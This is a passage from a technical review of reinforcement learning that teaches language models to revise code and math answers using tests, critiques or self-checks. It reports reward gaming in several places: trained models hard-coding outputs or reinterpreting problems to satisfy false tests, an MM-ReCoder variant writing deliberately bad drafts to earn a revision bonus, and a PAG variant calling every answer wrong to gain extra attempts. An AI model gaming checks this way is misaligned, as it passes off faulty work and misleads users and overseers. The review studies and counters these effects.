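| CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% | 20% | 4% |

The two methods repaired wrong programs equally often, but CoCoS performed better overall because it broke fewer correct ones. This matters a great deal when the model isn't given the test results. In RLEF, the public tests protect correct programs from harmful revisions.

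With DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, CoCoS gained more from revision than the separate corrector on MBPP (12.2 points versus 0.6), but not on HumanEval, a set of problems outside the training data (about 2.4 versus 2.5). The researchers also found that SCoRe's protection of first drafts made training collapse in models this small.

The CoCoS reward is R = r₂ − 0.5r₁, so a better draft lowers it unless the revision also improves. Draft accuracy did not fall in the Qwen experiment, perhaps because training on revisions improves drafts too, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues found.

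### Multi-turn training in 2026

RLEF gives a program that is right on the third attempt the same reward as one that is right immediately. Several teams working on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, worry about this incentive. *MusaCoder* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final or best attempt encourages models to write weak drafts and then rely heavily on feedback. Its reward therefore depends mainly on the first attempt and less on later repairs. *LEAP* (2026) reports the same bias and restricts multi-turn training to harder tasks, partly because compiling and timing kernels is slow.

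Feedback on a kernel can also continue after the program is correct. In *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), the model revises its program up to five times, receiving the failed tests if the program fails and the measured speedup if it passes.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this training more efficient for competitive programming. They collected episodes of up to three attempts from one model, cut them off after each attempt, and trained the model to write only the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests that program passes. This works if a good model can recover from a bad draft in one step, so that an early mistake doesn't limit what is possible later. They prove that optimizing one step at a time reduces average reward by at most on the order of T√η, where T is the number of attempts and η bounds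 how far the trained model moves from the one that supplied the episodes.

COBALT was tested on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 175 LiveCodeBench problems published between January and April 2025. After up to eight rounds of revision, R1-Distill rose from 22.7% to 31.7% and Qwen3 from 32.3% to 38.5%. Not all of this gain comes from learning to revise, since ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts raised the models to 27.7% and 34.7% in the same revision setting. Training those versions further with COBALT added 3.5 and 3.2 points. On problems from the same source as the training data, it added more than 8 points to each.

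After three revisions, Qwen3 trained with COBALT solved 34.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 33.1% and 30.5% for two methods that train on whole episodes. Its first drafts solved 26.8%, compared with 29.1% and 28.4% for the other two. Chen and colleagues took the other methods' figures from another paper, which used different training data, and warn against treating the gaps as a controlled result. Small trained models thus still gain several points from revision, but no controlled comparison shows which training method is best.

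*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) tries to avoid running the tests. The model predicts what its program would print, compares this with the expected output, and then submits or fixes the program. Training starts with real results and may later switch to predicted ones. Because the model's predictions can be wrong, the method gives up the reliable feedback that makes code a clean test bed.

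### When the tests are wrong or incomplete

Real tests can also be wrong, so Chen and colleagues examined how far models rely on them. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests whose outputs differed, which meant a correct program would fail both, and left the other tests unchanged. In each round, the model received one failing test, either an original or an altered one.

All six models evaluated lost accuracy over the rounds on 184 such problems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. GPT-5 tended to follow whichever test it received last, so it often undid a bad change when a correct test appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated errors.

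After training on feedback, the small models more often changed their code to suit a false test. The number of such revisions rose from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill and from 229 to 855 for Qwen3. The researchers used GPT-5 to sort these revisions into types. In 435 of Qwen3's 855 cases, the program hard-coded an answer. In many others, the model reinterpreted the problem so that the false test would make sense, which is harder for a user to notice.

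This complements the RLEF experiment as evidence about learning. The trained models depend on the content of a test result enough to abandon correct programs because of it. A corrector that had only become better at programming would not be expected to follow false tests more often.

The researchers then added examples with false feedback, which made up about a third of the training data. Qwen3's count fell from 855 to 85. Its accuracy on the altered problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight rounds, whereas without these examples it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. Performance on LiveCodeBench dropped slightly, which the researchers attribute to the model becoming more reluctant to act on feedback. Paul and colleagues had found that a corrector stops using its critic when most of the training feedback is random. A smaller share of false feedback seems to make the corrector somewhat more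 cautious without making it ignore feedback altogether.

Tests that are correct but incomplete cause a different problem. The CodeContests evaluation problems have between one and seven public tests, with a median of one. A program that passes them may still have a bug, like the repaired `second_largest`, or may be written to fit only those inputs. RLEF uses private tests to penalize both kinds of program during training, but in use the model stops revising as soon as the public tests pass. When Gehring and colleagues drew the feedback from up to 20 tests, including private ones, the 70B model's accuracy rose by about 3 points on both the validation and test sets. The 8B model gained 0.9 points on the validation set and lost 1.6 on the test set.

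These results show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to act on feedback when the feedback is nearly always true, contains something the model doesn't know, and leads to a result that a program can check. They are only limited evidence about prose critiques. A critique such as "this argument is too long" may be a matter of taste, may not specify what to change, and comes with no test for when to stop revising. A corrector trained to trust test results could follow a mistaken critique as readily as a false test, but none of these training experiments measured whether this happens. The closest evidence is from the human explanations in the budget study, which GPT-4 used well without special training for the task. Angelica Chen and colleagues did train a corrector on human-written critiques of code.

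## Reinforcement learning on a model's revisions of its own answers

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to revise without feedback, as CoCoS does for code. In mathematics, a verifier scores the revisions against the answer key during training, and the model later revises without the verifier.

### Self-revision by prompting

Early papers reported that models could improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated several of these experiments, in which a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the researchers used the answer key to stop revision at a right answer. Without the key, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell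 from 75.8% to 41.8%. A model working alone could not match the key's damage rate of zero, meaning that no right answers were changed to wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues found that extra samples and weak first prompts can also produce apparent improvement. When three copies of a model debated their answers to GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. An earlier study had reported that revision raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1.

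The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too sweeping for newer models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that a second pass raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 25.5 points. The same pass also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, so the damage that Huang and colleagues described still occurs.

### Why supervised training fell short

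Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced SCoRe, the best-known method for training self-revision. They first tried supervised training on pairs of attempts by Gemini 1.5 Flash at problems from the MATH dataset. One version followed STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning, and kept only pairs with a wrong first attempt and a right second one. The other, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. Pair-SFT resembles self-corrective learning, except that one model both drafts and revises. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right.

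The table gives percentages of all 500 test problems, so its last two columns are not repair and damage rates.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
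| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Supervised training mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. When the training data included pairs in which both answers were correct, Pair-SFT changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the text changed between attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits, which they call "behavior collapse."

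The second problem was that the errors in the training data no longer matched the model's own. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but worse at correcting first attempts it had just written itself. The same thing happened with code. A Pair-SFT model repaired 59.8% of faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, up from 47.3% before training. But on HumanEval, where it revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

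Training on fresh attempts removes the mismatch but doesn't prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward the second attempt, both attempts improved together and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and copying it. Copying is easier to learn, but it doesn't help on a new problem when the first answer is wrong.

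### The two stages of SCoRe

In SCoRe, the model attempts a problem, receives a fixed instruction to correct any error, and attempts it again. In one example, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The first attempt correctly reduces the product to 4 · 6 · 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. The second replaces 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and gets 24, then correctly gives the remainder as 3.

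Stage one rewards only the second attempt and penalizes changes to the first:

r₂ − β₂ · KL(first attempts now ‖ first attempts of the base model).

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for first attempts have moved from those of the original, or base, model. Because the penalty keeps first attempts about as good as before, copying them brings no more reward than it did at the start, so the model has to write better second attempts to increase its reward.

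Stage two trains both attempts. The first earns r₁, which is 1 if it is right, and the second earns r₂ plus a bonus for progress, α(r₂ − r₁). A small penalty still discourages drift from the base model. With α = 2, the second attempt earns:

| First to second attempt | r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
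| Right to wrong | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With the bonus, a right second attempt earns 3 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was wrong (3 against 0) or right (1 against −2). On average, therefore, the bonus doesn't favor repairing answers over preserving them, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a way to emphasize changes in correctness. The bonus makes second attempts count three times as much as they otherwise would, and 11 times as much with α = 10, the value in the experiments.

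The bonus could also encourage bad first attempts. If training rewarded the model for the total over both attempts, r₁ + r₂ + 2(r₂ − r₁), a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3, while two right answers would earn only 2. SCoRe avoids this by training the first attempt on r₁ alone.

### What SCoRe improved

SCoRe raised accuracy on second attempts from 41.4% to 64.4%. Across the 500 problems, the base model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, whereas the trained model corrected 29 and spoiled 7. Revision went from a net loss of 56 correct answers to a net gain of 22, an improvement of 78, of which 72 came from spoiling fewer right answers. The trained model also corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers, 14.5% compared with about 10%, because it made slightly more corrections and had fewer wrong answers to start with.

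Training improved repair much more on code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval without showing it any test results. The base model's accuracy rose from 53.7% on the first attempt to 56.7% on the second, while the trained model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. Training raised the repair rate from 17% to 32% and lowered the damage rate from 9% to 6%. The improvement came from revision, since the trained model's first attempts were slightly worse than the base model's.

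The researchers then removed parts of the method and trained again on MATH.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| No stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Removing either stage one or the bonus cuts the gain from revision by about half. Since 2 points is only 10 problems, these results are modest evidence that both parts matter.

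A later replication found less benefit from SCoRe. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, wrote their own version because the original code was not public. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached 63.9% on the same kind of MATH test, compared with 64.0% for ordinary two-attempt reinforcement learning. With Llama3-8B, the figures were 35.2% and 35.4%. SCoRe did better with Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 37.4% over four tests against 36.9%. Jiang and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have found the best settings for SCoRe, but its two stages evidently don't guarantee an advantage on other models.

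### Checking an answer before revising it

In PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier), the model answers, writes a check of its answer that ends in a verdict, and revises only if the verdict is "wrong". During training, the model gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 1 for each correct verdict. After training, it has no answer key and relies on its own verdicts.

The check also keeps the model from learning to repeat its answers unchanged. If the model has correctly judged an answer to be wrong, copying it earns no reward. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer regardless of its judgment, it quickly stopped making changes.

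In one experiment, rewards from the revision also counted towards the verdict that came before it. The model learned to call every answer wrong, because that verdict gave it another attempt and another chance of a reward. To prevent this, PAG trains each step only on its own reward, much as SCoRe does with its first attempt.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, PAG raised accuracy on MATH from 62.2% to 65.2% between attempts. The trained model correctly judged 91.2% of its right answers and 65.8% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it therefore sent about 25 wrong ones and 5 or 6 right ones for revision, for a net gain of 3 right answers. Revision fixed at most 8 or 9 of the 25 wrong answers, and that many only if it also spoiled every right answer it received. This model found errors more easily than it fixed them, so an outside critique would have to include more than a judgment that the answer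 is wrong.

### Many revisions of one draft

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two attempts differently. The model takes a picture of a chart and writes Python code to reproduce it. It then receives the image or error message produced by running the code, and revises its code.

MM-ReCoder uses GRPO, a method that samples a group of outputs for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If each output is a whole episode with its own draft, an episode can score well because the model copies a good draft. In the first stage of training, the model therefore writes one draft and eight revisions of it, so any difference in score within the group must come from the revisions. In the second stage, the model writes a new draft for each episode, and training covers both the draft and the revision.

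The researchers compared several arrangements using a score from 0 to 100 for how well the text, colors, layout and chart type match the original. The last three columns are percentages.

| Training | Draft score | Revised score | Charts improved | Charts worsened | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 46.9 |
| Whole episodes with bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
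| Shared draft only | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Shared draft, then whole episodes | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 21.6 |

The second row shows the failure that SCoRe's separate rewards are meant to prevent. Training gave a bonus for any revision that scored higher than its draft, and applied it to the whole episode, including the draft. The model learned to write terrible drafts, more than a third of which didn't run, and then improve them. Its revisions scored 17.6 points higher than its drafts, by far the largest gain in the table, but its final charts were only 0.4 points better than those of the model trained without a bonus.

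For the final model, the researchers added a reward based on another model's judgment of the images. The final model's revised charts scored 84.8, compared with 84.3 for a version trained to write code in a single attempt. Part of the improvement between attempts came from fixing code that had failed to run. Among charts that rendered on both attempts, the average score rose by only 0.3 points.

All these methods need the model to make some successful revisions before training can reinforce them. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that models that reason about images so rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one that ordinary reinforcement learning has too few successes to learn from. It creates more examples by pairing separate attempts. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement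 learning failed to teach self-correction in Korean to models that reasoned poorly in that language. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that preparing a model for self-correction training by first training it on preferences between individual reasoning steps gave more robust results than supervised preparation or none.

### RISE and the value of extra samples

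Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, trained models to revise their answers over five attempts. Their method, RISE, came shortly before SCoRe and is closer to supervised training than SCoRe is. The current model makes a series of attempts at a problem. For each attempt, the researchers obtain a better answer, either from a stronger model or by taking the best of 16 samples from the model itself. They then train the model to write the better answer after seeing its earlier attempts. Each example's weight grows exponentially with its reward, measured relative to the average for that problem. They repeat the process with the updated model.

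After two rounds of training on answers from a stronger model, Llama2-7B solved 37.3% of GSM8K problems on its first attempt and 55.0% with a majority vote over five successive attempts. But a majority vote over five independent first attempts by the same model reached 51.0%, so 13.7 of the 17.7 points gained were available without revision.

| Model and test | One attempt | Vote over five independent attempts | Vote over five successive attempts |
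|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama2-7B, MATH | 5.8% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 6.7% | 9.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K, self-taught | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, self-taught | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |

When a stronger model supplied the better answers, revision helped Mistral-7B much more than extra samples did. The self-taught models, however, would have done better by answering from scratch each time than by revising. Qu and colleagues think this is because they could run only one round of self-taught training.

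Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one at first. Qu and colleagues suggest that some answers may be too hard to produce in one pass, and that earlier attempts give the model more text to build on. During training, the right answer did become easier to predict when the model was given its earlier attempts. Qu and colleagues don't expect this to help with facts that the model never learned.

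### Better first answers or better revision

Training on revisions can also improve first answers, so the table compares each trained model with the original model and with one trained by reinforcement learning to answer only once. All figures are percentages of mathematics problems answered correctly.

| Method and model | Original model, first answer | Trained to answer once, first answer | Trained to revise, first answer | Trained to revise, final answer |
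|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6 | 61.8 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| SCoRe replication, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| PAG, Llama3-8B | 28.7 | 32.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 |
| PAG, Qwen2.5-7B (four tests) | 32.7 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 38.3 |

Most of the improvement is in the first answer. SCoRe's final answers are 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers, and 7.4 of those points come from better first answers. In the other rows, the first answer accounts for 64% to 81% of the improvement. Training a model to answer only once achieves much of the same improvement. The final answers of models trained to revise are 2.3 to 4.3 points more accurate than the single answers of models trained to answer once. For SCoRe the difference is 2.6 points, or 13 problems out of 500, so chance could explain a good part of it.

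A second sample can't explain the rest by itself, because these results count only the last answer, without a vote, and a fresh attempt is no more likely to be right on average than the first. Jiang and colleagues' models trained to answer once gained at most 0.8 points when asked to try again, and Kumar and colleagues' model trained that way lost 2.4. The models trained on two attempts therefore learned something about revising, but they may have learned to solve the problem again more carefully instead of examining the draft. Hiding the draft or replacing it with another could test this.

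Extra samples help when a system can vote among them. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues found that voting among 32 independent solutions raised SCoRe's accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions and revising each once raised it by 10.5 points. Using the second half of the budget for self-revision was therefore better than using it for more independent solutions, unlike in the self-taught version of RISE.

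Even after this training, models leave many fixable errors. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took 16 solutions already revised by SCoRe, picked out the weak ones, and redirected the model's reasoning partway through. Average accuracy rose by 11.8 points, but the share of problems with at least one right solution rose by only 1.8 points. Most of the remaining errors were therefore on problems the model could already solve some of the time.

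### Training without outside critiques

SCoRe gives the model the same instruction after every first attempt, so training doesn't reward it for responding to differences between critiques. The instruction mentions a possible error "because of lack of understanding of the question". In the remainder problem, the model had understood the question but made an arithmetic error, which it fixed anyway. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which retrained SCoRe as a baseline, describes the model as getting no opposing argument and no verdict. Such training might make a model more willing to change a draft when a critique calls for it. It might equally teach the model to treat any comment, whatever its content, as a cue to check its own work.

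The prompt in RISE states that the draft is wrong. In one set of tests, the researchers stopped each run at the first right answer, so this statement was always true, and Llama2-7B solved 68.4% of GSM8K problems within five attempts. In most tests, though, the same prompt followed both right and wrong answers, so a model could keep a right answer only by disregarding the prompt. Qu and colleagues found that the trained model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones in later attempts, and they describe it as tolerant of noisy feedback. This tolerance is useful when the feedback is false, but a model that has learned to discount feedback may also ignore a correct critique.

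In PAG, the model writes something like a critique of its own answer before revising it. Jiang and colleagues measured whether the model's verdicts were right, but a right verdict can come with a mistaken explanation. Giving the model a critique written for a different answer would show whether the revision depends on the explanation or only on the verdict.

Only MM-ReCoder showed the model real outside feedback, which consisted of images and error messages but no written critique asking for a particular change. The error messages probably helped the model fix code that didn't run. But every version in the comparison of training methods received the same kind of feedback, so the results don't show how much the feedback contributed.

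To test directly whether training on self-revision teaches a model to use advice, one could give matched critiques, shuffled critiques and no critiques to a model trained to revise its own answers and to another trained to answer once. If the training does teach this, the first model should gain more from the matched critiques. RL2F tests the reverse by training a model with an outside teacher and then checking whether it can correct itself alone.

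## Reinforcement learning with feedback from an outside teacher

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) replaces SCoRe's fixed instruction with a teacher that comments on each wrong answer the model gives during training. The method is called RL2F, short for reinforcement learning with language feedback.

The Google DeepMind researchers first tested how well existing models use such comments. GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5 attempted hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning over several turns, and a teacher commented on each wrong answer. Many problems were still unsolved after the last turn. On HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems from a graduate class, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on the first answer, but GPT-5 improved more over later turns. So solving a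 problem alone and using comments on a failed attempt are partly separate abilities.

### One episode of RL2F

The model in training is the student, which both drafts and revises. An episode has four steps:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer.
2. A verifier checks the answer. If it is right, the student earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the conversation together with privileged information, such as the reference solution or the output of hidden tests. It then writes a comment that should help the student without giving the answer away.
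4. The student reads the whole conversation so far and answers again.

The last three steps repeat until the student answers correctly or reaches the turn limit. If it reaches the limit without a correct answer, the reward is 0. A student that can solve the problem alone can still earn the full reward without using the comments, but otherwise the comments are its only source of new information.

The teacher can be the same model as the student. It is given the correct solution, which makes the mistake in a failed attempt much easier to find. Because no stronger model is needed, training data is easy to produce, and any problem with a checkable answer can become a conversation.

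A teacher that knows the answer may reveal it. To measure this, Klissarov and colleagues searched the comments for the reference answer and had a language model judge whether each comment gave the solution away. These checks flagged an average of 0.3% of cases, far too few to explain the differences between models. However, this figure is for existing models, and training gives a student an incentive to draw out as much of the solution as it can. A comment can also supply much of a solution without stating the final answer. In one published conversation, the teacher tells the student which term to remove from an equation. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, correcting a step helps considerably more than pointing to it.

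### Results with the teacher present

Klissarov and colleagues used RL2F to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on competition mathematics and tested it on 500 other problems from the same collection. They trained one copy of the model on worked solutions and another by single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards one answer per problem. All three versions did about equally well on the first answer. When a teacher commented on their mistakes, the RL2F version pulled further ahead with each turn. It also gained more than the others from later turns on programming problems, where the teacher's comments drew on unit tests.

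They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, on a private set of harder mathematics problems. With a teacher, it nearly matched the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2. The table gives its scores with a teacher in three areas outside mathematics.

| Test | Original model | Single-turn reinforcement learning | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
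| Codeforces (programming) | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |
| Average | 31.93 | 31.86 | 38.86 |

RL2F raised scores by about 7 points on average, whereas single-turn training on mathematics did not raise them. Two thirds of RL2F's gain comes from the linguistic puzzles. The scores have no error margins.

The researchers also tested the model on ten multi-turn tasks without a teacher, including poker, Wordle and maze navigation. RL2F beat both other versions on seven of them. Its scores averaged 53.5, compared with 48.8 for the original model and 48.3 after single-turn training. (The paper's own averages are about 2 points lower, with nearly the same gaps.) The largest gains over the original were 19 points on sorting words into hidden groups and 12.5 points in the maze.

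RL2F lowered the model's score on Aider, a code-editing test, from 21.33 to 18.67. Of the ten tasks, code editing is the closest to what a corrector does. Single-turn training lowered the score more, to 12.15, so the drop may be due more to training on mathematics than to the teacher.

The single-turn control shows that the gain with a teacher doesn't come merely from better problem solving, but not that the student follows the teacher's comments. A problem counts as solved if any answer within the turn limit is right, and the original model sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word. A student that had only learned to vary its answers, as Gehring and colleagues' code models did when the feedback was useless, would therefore also score higher. RL2F has no retry control to rule this out.

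Published conversations give some evidence of how the students respond to feedback. In one, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash gives −1/(x − t) as the long-range behavior of the solution to an equation, and repeats this answer after two comments. The RL2F version starts with the same answer, tries a nonzero constant after a comment that the solution need not tend to zero, and reaches the accepted answer, 1 + 1/√(x − t), after another comment. Klissarov and colleagues describe the difference as greater "in-context plasticity", meaning that the trained model changes its answer more readily given new information.

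But the two versions received different comments. The second comment to the original model suggested adding a correction to the solution that tends to zero, which would not have led to the accepted answer. So the other version was more responsive in this comparison, but it also received better comments.

### Social meta-learning

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same training in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, and several of the researchers worked on both papers. Social meta-learning is a term from developmental psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 mathematics problems with up to four turns per conversation, then tested it with up to ten, again with the teacher present. The reward is multiplied by 0.7 with each turn, so a right answer on the fourth turn receives about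 a third of the reward for one on the first. This discourages the student from writing weak drafts and waiting for help.

Conversations take more computation than single answers, so Cook and colleagues added a control that used single-turn reinforcement learning with four times as many sampled answers per problem. The control model's first answers were about as good as those of the model trained on conversations, but it fell behind over more turns. The model trained on four-turn conversations kept improving through the tenth turn. Transfer also worked in the other direction, with training on code improving the use of feedback in mathematics.

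An untrained student gave better answers with a stronger teacher at test time, presumably because the teacher's comments contained more information. Using a stronger teacher during training made much less difference when all the students later worked with the same teacher. This supports the claim that a copy of the student is a good enough teacher for training.

Two further results are better evidence that the training affects how the student uses comments. In the first, Cook and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each comment. This probability rose steadily for a student trained on successful conversations but showed no clear trend for the original model. Extra attempts can't produce this result by luck, because the measure doesn't depend on which answer the model happens to write next. But the conversation also includes the student's earlier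 attempts, so the comments may not account for the whole effect.

The second result comes from problems in which a simulated user starts with an incomplete question and adds one fact per turn, without correcting anything. The original model solved 62.7% of these mathematics problems, compared with 92.0% when it received the whole problem at once. Single-turn reinforcement learning raised the score on the incomplete problems only to 63.7%, while training on conversations raised it to 69.9%. Repeated attempts are of limited use here because the first message leaves out facts the answer depends on, so the student must have become better at combining information from several turns. It still did 24 points worse than on complete problems.

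A model facing an incomplete question could also ask for what is missing, but the training did little to encourage this. Cook and colleagues added a preliminary stage called Q-priming. When the student answers wrongly, they sometimes replace the answer with a question, with a probability that starts high and falls by a quarter with each turn. The student model writes these questions itself while looking at the teacher's private information, so they are useful. After supervised training on these conversations and then reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification on the incomplete problems and made far fewer premature guesses.

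### Revising without the teacher

For RL2F's second result, on self-revision, Klissarov and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's side of the conversation as well as its own. The student learns to predict each comment from the problem and the attempts so far, without the privileged information that the teacher used to write it. To predict a comment that a term doesn't belong in an equation, for example, the student has to recognize the error itself. At test time, the student answers, comments on its answer as the teacher might, and answers again.

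Models trained this way improved over successive rounds without outside help, and did better than in the runs where a privileged teacher supplied the comments. This is the clearest case so far of training on outside feedback leading to self-revision, because the student learned to imitate feedback based on information it couldn't see.

It is odd that a model without the answer is a better guide than a teacher who has it. One explanation is that the comments on training problems contain parts of the reference solutions, so the model also learns mathematics by predicting them. Its answers would then improve whether or not its comments helped. The scoring may also matter. If these runs, like those with a teacher, count a problem as solved once any attempt is right, the model gets credit for answers it might later have abandoned. Having the same model try again without writing comments would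 show how much the comments contribute.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with different models. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. The student was then tested on logic puzzles and mathematics problems, where it revised its answers for up to five rounds using its own critiques. In mathematics, rewarding the student for self-critiques that led to good revisions made little difference to how much it improved over the rounds. When the student also trained to predict the larger model's critiques, it improved considerably more. Most of the improvement came within a few rounds.

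Imitating an outside critic therefore seems to have taught the student something that rewards for its own critiques did not. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of a critic's help during training was better first answers, whereas at least part of the benefit in the newer experiments seems to have been better revision.

### Feedback that only improves the first answer

Song and colleagues wanted a model that answers well the first time, since users would rather not have to correct it. Self-revision was a side result. In their main tests, the critic is present only during training. Two other methods that aim for good first answers are Critique-GRPO (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and MulFeRL (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

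| Method | Feedback in training | Feedback at test time | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL2F | After each wrong answer | Yes, with separate tests without a teacher | Right within the turn limit |
| Social meta-learning | After each wrong answer | Yes | Right within the turn limit |
| Song and colleagues' methods | After the first answer | No, apart from the self-critique test | First answer |
| Critique-GRPO | When every attempt fails | No | First answer |
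| MulFeRL | When every attempt fails | No, apart from one test | First answer |

Rewarding success over several turns doesn't necessarily improve first answers. On a puzzle about which characters are lying, Song and colleagues' student got 35.2% of first answers right after ordinary two-turn reinforcement learning, compared with 37.3% after single-turn training. On another puzzle, however, two-turn training did much better, at 95.0% against 12.5%. Their first remedy is to have the student write an answer, read the critique and revise, then train it to make the good revisions more probable as responses to the original question alone.

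This requires a change in how training scores the revisions. Suppose that two of eight first answers are right and that, after critiques, all eight revisions are. The usual method subtracts the revisions' average reward from each revision's reward. Since both are 1, every revision scores 0 and the student learns nothing. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average for the first answers, which is 0.25, so each revision scores 0.75. On the puzzle about liars, this raised the share of right first answers to 80.2%. Their second remedy, predicting the critiques, raised it to 88.0%. On MATH problems the gains were smaller, from 52.6% with single-turn training to 54.8% with the first remedy and 56.7% with the second.

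The last figure shows that predicting critiques improves first answers, so some of the apparent skill at self-revision may be this general improvement.

MulFeRL deals with the opposite problem, in which every attempt fails and the rewards are again all equal. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts will fail about two-thirds of the time. Li and colleagues have GPT-4o summarize what went wrong in the eight attempts and suggest how to fix it. If this raises the success rate to 30%, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the next eight attempts will succeed, and training can then reinforce it. When all eight new attempts succeed, a separate loss compares them with the earlier failures.

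In MulFeRL's formal description, the model is given the problem and the advice for its new attempts, but not the failed attempts, so it is solving the problem again with hints rather than revising a draft. At test time it gets no advice. Its average accuracy over eight tests was 46.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 39.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the advised attempts were left out of training, accuracy on the two tests used for this comparison fell to that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

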